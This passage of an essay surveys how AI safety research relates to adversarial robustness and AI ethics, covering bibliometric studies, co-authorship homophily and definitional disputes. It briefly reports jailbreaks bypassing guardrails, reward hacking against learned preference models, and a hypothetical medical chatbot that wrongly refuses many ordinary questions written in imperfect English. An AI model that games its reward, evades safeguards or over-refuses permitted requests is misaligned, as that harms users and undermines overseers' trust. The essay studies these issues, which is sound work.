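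Robustness was the most cohesive area. Its largest cluster, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples. This may be partly because the search terms included "adversarial example" but not "distributional shift", which Toner and Acharya left out as too common elsewhere in machine learning. They also suggested that the prestige of adversarial examples might have led researchers to neglect related problems.

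*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was not in any of the eight clusters. It was the second most-cited work in a separate cluster on the future of AI, between Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. This suggests that the paper had closer citation links to general writing about AI risk than to research on attacks. The robustness literature seems to have grown mostly without help from safety researchers.

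Probasco and colleagues, also at CSET, examined whether researchers and officials mean the same things by the same words. They searched the titles and abstracts of 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 terms, nearly all from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. About 14% of the papers, or 322,209, used at least one term. For each term, they reviewed the 50 most-cited papers from 2021 by hand.

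"Reliability" and "robustness" were the most common terms, and many authors used "robustness" much as NIST does, for a system's ability to maintain its performance in varied circumstances. Only about half of the "safety" papers used the word in NIST's sense. The rest used AI to make something else safer, such as construction or manufacturing. "Security" matched NIST's sense less often, with about a third of the papers addressing the security of AI itself. Roughly half used AI to solve security problems, and another eight mentioned security only in passing, including one about food security. According to the study's executive summary, however, most uses of both words match NIST's.

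Both studies describe the field before ChatGPT. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers found in late 2023. Attack and defence formed one of four distinct groups of terms in the abstracts, but adversarial attacks ranked only sixth among eight types of risk, while noise and outliers in data ranked first. This result probably differs from Toner and Acharya's because of how the papers were selected. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded any paper whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI, and an attack paper can easily be published without stating such a need.

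The most recent count comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study mainly about how safety research treats racial harm. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 a year, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. The share of safety papers about robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%, though the 18% represents only about six papers, and the category also includes alignment training. Over the whole period, red teaming and adversarial robustness made up a quarter of safety papers. Only 14 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about scheming or deception, and two were about control, so the alliance had produced far more work at these conferences on people who attack models than on models that act against people. The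 count excludes workshops and preprints, where more work on scheming, deception and control may appear.

These results depend heavily on definitions. Silva and Oduro count the robustness of language models as safety but put the robustness of narrow image models under "reliability". Of the 1,882 papers that *Mind the Gap!* had classified as safety, their own system classified only 27% as safety and 31% as reliability. ETO, a data project linked to CSET, counts adversarial inputs and distributional shift as safety but leaves out most research on privacy, which is a standard part of security. It also leaves out the use of AI to make other things safer, which avoids the confusion that Probasco and colleagues found.

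### What safety research gained, and what fitted badly

Safety researchers mainly gained a stricter standard of evidence. Companies build guardrails by collecting many prohibited requests and training a model to refuse them. The model will probably do well if the company then tests it on similar requests. Security researchers searched for requests that the collection had missed, and Qi and colleagues report getting around the guardrails easily. Safety researchers also gained reviewers who would ask whether a defence had been tested against an attack designed to defeat it.

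Companies were slower to adopt this way of thinking. Qi and colleagues counted 299 uses of "safety" in a 2023 technical report on one of Meta's Llama models, and five uses of "security", none of which concerned the security of AI.

Attack-and-defence papers are a poor fit for safety problems that can arise without an attacker, such as side effects and wrongly specified goals. Khlaaf argues that threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and how, is a poor way to find the harms that a system causes by itself. Khlaaf also thinks that alignment can't replace safety engineering, since a system can do what its owners intend and still hurt someone. For example, a self-driving car should get into the correct lane before a turn. To avoid causing a crash, it also needs a separate safety rule against crossing into that lane if this would force another driver to brake, speed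 up or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared.

The strict standard can also lead reviewers to reject useful work. Suppose a change to the chatbot cuts the dangerous answers to worried patients from 20 to 5, but people who try to get around the safeguards still get 290 dangerous answers, down from 300. Reviewers who specialise in attacks would probably call this a failed defence, even though patients would be much safer. Qi and colleagues cite a real case from image recognition, in which a defence that attackers had defeated still made a model better at handling ordinary image corruption.

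### The objection about small changes to images

Much early research on attacks dealt with tiny changes to images. A sceptic could object that this reveals little about advanced AI, since a system that deceives its users or pursues the wrong goal doesn't do so because someone altered a few pixels. Hendrycks and colleagues made the related complaint that real attackers don't have to keep their changes small. Silva and Oduro had a similar concern, and put narrow image models under "reliability" so that general gains in reliability would not count as progress on safety.

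Qi and colleagues answer a similar objection about chatbots. Critics had argued that getting a chatbot to ignore its guardrails was harmless, because its answers to dangerous questions were too naive to be useful in practice. Qi and colleagues reply that a broken guardrail is a security failure in itself, and that researchers should learn to protect guardrails before models become more dangerous. Models have become far more capable since they wrote this in 2024, which makes their reply more convincing. The same argument can be made for work on images, which let researchers learn how defences fail without causing harm or needing many resources.

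This is a better defense of the methods than of the particular results. Language models' safety filters are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, and researchers also use adaptive testing on these models. But a proof that an image classifier withstands every change smaller than some limit guarantees nothing about a chatbot, because an attacker can completely reword a request while still asking for the same thing. *Auto-ART* (2026), which reviews robustness testing since 2020, also describes a shift from the simplest tests, which use a single measure of the size of a change, to several kinds of attack and agent-driven methods.

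Robustness also matters for alignment when there is no human attacker. When developers use a model of human preferences to train a system, as Amodei, Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, the system tends to find any behaviour that the model overrates, much as an attacker would. If the model is accurate only on ordinary behaviour, the system may learn something that scores well but that nobody wants, which is both reward hacking and a failure of robustness.

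## Safety research and the fairness and ethics community

Safety researchers and robustness specialists could work together without agreeing about the long-term future of AI. Cooperation with fairness researchers was harder, because many of them thought that worrying about the long-term future did harm. The names "trustworthy ML" and "responsible AI" already covered both safety and fairness research, and two recent studies have tried to measure how much the research itself overlapped.

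### Two complaints

Critics of existential safety say it draws money, talent and attention away from harms that AI causes now, especially to marginalised communities. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda and colleagues, 2025) collects popular versions of this "distraction argument". Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher known for work on bias in face analysis, sees talk of existential risk as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that such talk also helps the companies look safety-minded and helps political leaders distract from their failures on present problems. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

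*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replies to the editorial. It relies on the risk-management principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good answer to people who dismiss existential risk as science fiction, though a weaker one to people who think the risk deserves some attention but gets too much.

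In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, people who encountered accounts of existential risk became more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites the result as evidence against the idea that such accounts distract individuals. But the experiment does not show whether discussion of existential risk diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

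Whether funding for safety research takes money from fairness research depends on what the money would otherwise have paid for. Open Philanthropy's $5 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems came from its work on advanced AI and would probably not have gone to fairness. NSF's own share was public money that it could have spent on either field. The two groups of applicants didn't compete in the same call, however, because NSF and Amazon had started a joint programme on fairness in AI in 2019, four years before NSF's safety programme. Competition is more direct when a department can hire only one person to work on the harms of AI.

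Safety researchers, in turn, complain that ethics researchers make recommendations that nobody can implement. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller call this the "scoping argument" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. An engineer who is told to make a model more just or inclusive still has to decide what to change in its design or training.

Ethics researchers can answer that many of their recommendations are meant for people other than engineers. Suppose the chatbot in the earlier example gives its worst advice to patients who write in imperfect English. Without changing the model, a clinic could refer those patients to a nurse, and a regulator could require the company to publish error rates for different groups. Ethics researchers have also produced tools for engineers, such as fairness metrics and audits. Safety researchers have a similar problem, since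 nobody knows how to write down the human values that an aligned system should follow.

### What "trustworthy" and "responsible" achieved

The two broad names avoided this dispute because they covered both groups' concerns without ranking them. The call for a November 2026 AAAI symposium, ATRACC's *The 3rd Symposium on AI Trustworthiness and Risk Assessment for Challenged Contexts*, covers ways to measure fairness, reliability, robustness, security, privacy and several other properties. A fairness researcher and a robustness researcher could both submit a paper without taking a position on human extinction. ICML and ICLR similarly put the two groups in one subject area.

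But a list also lets people keep to their own topic. AIGOV, a workshop on AI governance, safety and responsible AI, lists alignment methods under "Technical AI Governance" and fairness under "Ethical AI Implementation", so someone can submit a paper under one heading without having read anything that belongs under the other.

The names "trustworthy AI" and "responsible AI" may not sound neutral. Roytburg and Miller included both in their list of ethics keywords, along with terms such as "algorithmic accountability". If other researchers also associate these names with ethics, a safety researcher who adopts one may seem to be joining the fairness and ethics community.

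### How often the two groups write together

In December 2025, Roytburg and Miller released the first large-scale measurement of the divide. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025: four on machine learning or AI in general, five on language processing, and AIES, FAccT and SaTML. They did not include preprints or the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML.

They then wrote lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. On 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but also produced many false matches. So they used a language model to read the title and abstract of each of the 11,831 papers that matched a keyword, and keep those whose main subject was AI safety or AI ethics. On a sample of 120 decisions, two human annotators agreed with the model more than 90% of the time. The filtering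 left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Each paper's score is the share of its matched keywords that came from the safety list. A paper that scores 1 is pure safety, one that scores 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. An abstract that contains "jailbreaking", "red teaming" and "trustworthy AI" would score two thirds and count as mixed, but without the third term it would be pure safety. Roytburg and Miller classified 2,874 papers as safety, 2,959 as ethics and 609, or 9.5%, as mixed. They scored authors in the same way, by combining the scores of each author's papers.

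They then linked authors who had written a paper together and measured homophily, the share of links that join people in the same group. If S is the number of links between two safety researchers, E the number between two ethics researchers and X the number that join one of each, homophily is

h = (S + E) / (S + E + X).

Suppose Ivy, Jon and Kai write a safety paper together, and Lea, Max and Noor write an ethics paper. Each paper creates three links. Kai and Lea then write an ethics paper, which creates a seventh. All six also have a solo paper in their original field. Six of the seven links stay within a group, so homophily is 6/7, or 86%. Three of the four links involving safety researchers stay within safety, which gives 75%, and the ethics figure is the same. The group figures are lower because the link between Kai and Lea counts against both groups but only once in the total.

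Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of links were between people in the same group, a measure of homophily. The share was 73.5% for links involving at least one safety author and 68.2% for links involving at least one ethics author. If links had formed regardless of group, the overall figure would have been about half.

### The authors in the middle

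Roytburg and Miller say that over four fifths of collaborations are between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. That is hard to reconcile with their own classification, in which 2,328 of the 4,564 authors (51%) are mixed, like Kai in the example, who has two safety papers and one on ethics. They don't explain how they counted collaborations with mixed authors, and the choice makes a large difference to the result.

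| How the count treats Kai | Links counted | Links within a group | Homophily |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a safety researcher, because most of Kai's papers are on safety | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| Left out | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| As a member of a third, mixed group | 7 | 4 | 57% |

From the published figures, Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned each author with both safety and ethics papers to one side. If they had left these mixed authors out, homophily would have been exactly 100%, because a paper shared by a safety author and an ethics author would count for both and make at least one of them mixed.

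A third group is also unlikely, because the three percentages fit a network with only two groups. For every 100 links between the groups, 73.5% for safety implies about 277 links within safety, and 68.2% for ethics implies about 214 within ethics. Together, these make up 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, which matches the published figure. Roytburg and Miller also recalculated homophily after removing the 100, 200, 300 and 400 best-connected authors, and the same arithmetic reproduces all four results to within a tenth of a percentage point.

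So the 83.1% probably means that most links join people who lean the same way, and about half of these people have published something that matched the other side's keywords. This is much weaker than finding two groups of specialists with hardly any links between them.

Even the weaker finding may be exaggerated, because a joint paper helps determine the label of everyone who wrote it. If two people have two papers each and wrote one of them together, half of each person's record is identical, so they are likely to get the same label. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors at random, but shuffling removes this effect along with any real preference, so the test can't separate the two. A better test would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they did not write together.

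The study's other network largely avoids this problem. It links papers that share an author, and each paper gets its label from its own keywords. Homophily is 71.2% overall but only 46.5% for safety papers. By the same two-group arithmetic, more than half the links from safety papers lead to ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller attribute this to a small number of authors who connect the two literatures.

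The 51% probably overstates how many people do research in both fields, because a single keyword match is enough to make an author mixed, and the lists include common words such as "testing" and "validation" under safety and "transparency" and "copyright" under ethics. Some of these 2,328 people have studied both jailbreaking and racial bias, but others may only have used such a word.

### Whether a few people hold the two groups together

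Roytburg and Miller also report that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics, but their results table gives this figure for authors, not papers. Of the shortest co-author chains from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, 88.1% pass through the best-connected 5% of authors.

This apparent fragility is mostly a property of co-authorship in general, because people with many co-authors lie on most of the short routes between any two groups. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the top 5% still carried 86.4% of the chains. *What holds AI safety together?*, a preliminary analysis by social science doctoral students of 200 safety papers, found a similar pattern within safety research alone, where a few people with several affiliations connect universities and companies.

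The best evidence of separation is that chains of at most five links connect 16.9% of pairs with one author from each side, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. The preprint's appendix complicates this evidence. It gives 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to have a short connection to a given safety researcher than to a given colleague in ethics. With chains of up to seven links, the gap between the two sides is no longer statistically significant.

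Venues may account for part of the divide. Of the 6,442 papers, 1,349 came from FAccT and AIES, where computer scientists often write with lawyers and social scientists, and only 112 came from SaTML. The study also does not compare these fields with another neighbouring pair. Researchers in computer vision and robotics presumably write mostly with their own colleagues too, and this is not usually considered a schism.

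### Which problems they share

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared what the two groups study instead of who writes with whom. Their March 2026 paper used the 1,770 papers from FAccT and AIES and the 1,780 safety papers that they had collected by hand, partly from their earlier review. They listed 60 kinds of risk for ethics and 56 for safety, and one author assigned each paper up to three of these after reading its title and abstract. To find overlaps, the same author reread the papers with both lists available and noted when an ethics paper fitted a safety category or vice versa.

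They found several shared concerns, though the two groups often had different reasons for them.

| Shared concern | Typical interest in ethics papers | Typical interest in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explanations that people can understand and act on | Understanding and controlling what happens inside a model |
| Reproducibility and benchmarks | Whether the measurements support fair outcomes | Whether they reveal weak performance or dangerous abilities |
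| Governance | Who is liable when a system does harm | Keeping a system reliable from design to use |
| Human values | Drawing out the values of different people | Learning goals from demonstrations or feedback |

Other concerns appeared almost only in one community's papers. Ethics papers dealt with the management of workers by algorithm, unequal environmental effects, data collection without consent, and whether people can challenge automated decisions. Safety papers dealt with outsiders who tamper with an agent's reward signal, systems that improve themselves, and models whose written reasoning doesn't reflect how they reached an answer. Ethics researchers also often involved people affected by a system in their research, which safety researchers almost never did.

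Some of this contrast comes from how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose the papers. They took nearly all the ethics papers from two conferences that welcome social science, so a mathematical paper on fairness at NeurIPS would be missing and ethics would look less technical than it is. They took much of the safety literature from AI companies and institutes, which have the models and computers for technical experiments. They also excluded safety papers about a single application, but not ethics papers of this kind, so it is not surprising that the ethics papers covered areas such as mental health and social care more.

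Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the two literatures had become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers had moved closer to ethics papers. They warn that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound alike. The mixture of sources may also have contributed to this trend. The 383 papers from the earlier review end in 2023, so the most recent safety papers all come from the organisations and individuals added later, some of which specialise in governance.

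The two groups' research still overlaps significantly. Researchers in both study how to find out what people value and get a system to respect it, which is close to the definition of alignment. If they seldom write together, a lack of shared problems is not the main reason.

### The case for a wider "AI safety"

Two papers from 2025 propose to end the divide by broadening the meaning of "AI safety". In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that a close association with existential risk may exclude people who work on safety for other reasons and give the public the impression that safety researchers only study extinction. The association may also turn people who doubt the predictions of extinction against safety measures in general. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would prefer to treat AI safety as the latest branch of technological safety, which already covers aircraft and medicines.

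Their evidence is the review of 383 papers, which covers a wide range of ordinary problems. That breadth comes partly from how they searched. They looked for AI papers containing forms of "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" brings in many papers on noisy data by people who may never have thought of themselves as safety researchers. They also left out online forums and most preprints, where existential safety researchers publish much of their work. The review therefore shows that a broad literature uses these words, but not that the people who call themselves AI safety researchers have broad interests.

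Harding and Kirk-Giannini rely on argument instead of counting. They define AI safety as any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, and compare this definition with one limited to catastrophes and one limited to the methods of safety engineering. They ask which definition best explains why the field's central projects belong together and which would do most to reduce harm.

Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and its results apply to small harms as well as large ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. They also object that the catastrophic definition rewards people for holding the right beliefs. If two papers reported similar experiments, only the one that added a claim about future systems would count as safety research.

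The two proposals conflict over the role of engineering. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want to ground AI safety in established engineering practice, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject a definition based on engineering methods because it would exclude theoretical work, such as arguments about whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power. Such a definition would disadvantage existential safety researchers more than others.

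Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition doesn't cover all of AI ethics either. As they acknowledge, some researchers study whether a company or government has the right to let a machine decide at all, which is a question about legitimacy rather than harm. Someone who was correctly refused a loan based on a model's output may still be owed an explanation. An ethics researcher could reasonably object to classifying such questions as "safety".

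### Whether a wider name hides existential safety

People who worry about extinction object on practical grounds to widening the meaning of "AI safety" further. Krueger had already found that people could no longer tell from the term whether a researcher worked on extinction risk, and a wider meaning would make this worse. Funders might pay for "AI safety" and get no work relevant to the worst outcomes.

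Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer a version of this objection. They say research on catastrophes would lose its automatic priority but would still come first if it reduced harm the most. They suspect it would not come first, which is unlikely to reassure the people who raised the objection.

Their reply assumes that reviewers can compare the merits of very different projects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one proposal would almost certainly prevent 500 deaths from bad medical advice. Another would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in ten million, which for eight billion people means 800 fewer deaths on average. The second looks better, but if the true reduction is half as large, it prevents only 400 deaths on average and the first looks better. Reviewers could check the medical estimate within a few years, but they could not check the extinction estimate. A cautious panel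 would probably always choose the first proposal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that research on existing systems is much easier to assess.

One compromise would be to use "AI safety" for the whole field and "existential safety" for one part of it, as some researchers already do. That would answer the objection about visibility. Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose a separate discipline for existential risk under any name, but a named specialty could still share conferences and reviewers with the rest of the field. They want that kind of mixing, with research on social and catastrophic harms at the same venues, funders who don't require research to have a link to catastrophe, and AI companies without separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

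### A conference for both groups

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) includes both safety and ethics in its name. It is a non-profit organisation founded in 2024, with Stuart Russell as president, according to Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*. Its first conference took place at the OECD in Paris in February 2025. People could attend only by invitation, after submitting a statement of interest or a proposed talk or poster, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. Roytburg and Miller presented their study at the second conference in February 2026.

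The IASEAI proceedings list 58 items, including a study of which household tasks people want robots to do and a method of protecting privacy when language models handle personal information, neither of which belongs clearly to safety or ethics. One of the workshops, AIMII, was about manipulation and information integrity. This subject suits a joint conference because Roytburg and Miller classify manipulation by AI systems as a safety keyword and misinformation as an ethics keyword.

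Even so, Roytburg and Miller note that IASEAI's call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They would like joint tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both groups. It is too early to tell whether IASEAI has created new partnerships. A useful measure would be the share of its papers coauthored by someone who had previously published on safety and someone who had previously published on ethics.

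### Joint work or shared categories

So far the shared names seem to have produced mainly shared categories. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe "compartmentalized coexistence", in which the two groups use the same venues but pursue separate agendas. The term fits a subject area that contains both alignment and fairness, or a workshop that lists them under separate headings. NSF kept the two further apart by giving safety and fairness separate programmes, and researchers could apply to either without a partner from the other group.

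Joint work exists. The 609 mixed papers probably include some, and many of the mixed authors have published on both sides. But neither study links this work to the names. AAAI's special track would allow a rough test, because its name included "Responsible" in 2024 but not in 2023 or 2025. If the name encouraged collaboration, more of the 2024 papers should have authors from both sides. With 109 papers that year, only a large effect would be detectable, and changes to the track's topics and chairs in 2025 could also explain a difference between those two years.

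Some findings depend on both kinds of expertise. Suppose the company behind the medical chatbot strengthens its safeguards, and the chatbot's dangerous answers to people trying to get around them fall from 300 to 100. But it now refuses 3% of ordinary questions in fluent English and 12% of those in imperfect English, because it mistakes unusual phrasing for an attack. A safety paper might report only the first result and a fairness paper only the second, and both could appear in the same subject area at the same conference. Roytburg and Miller propose benchmarks on which a model must both resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly to score well.
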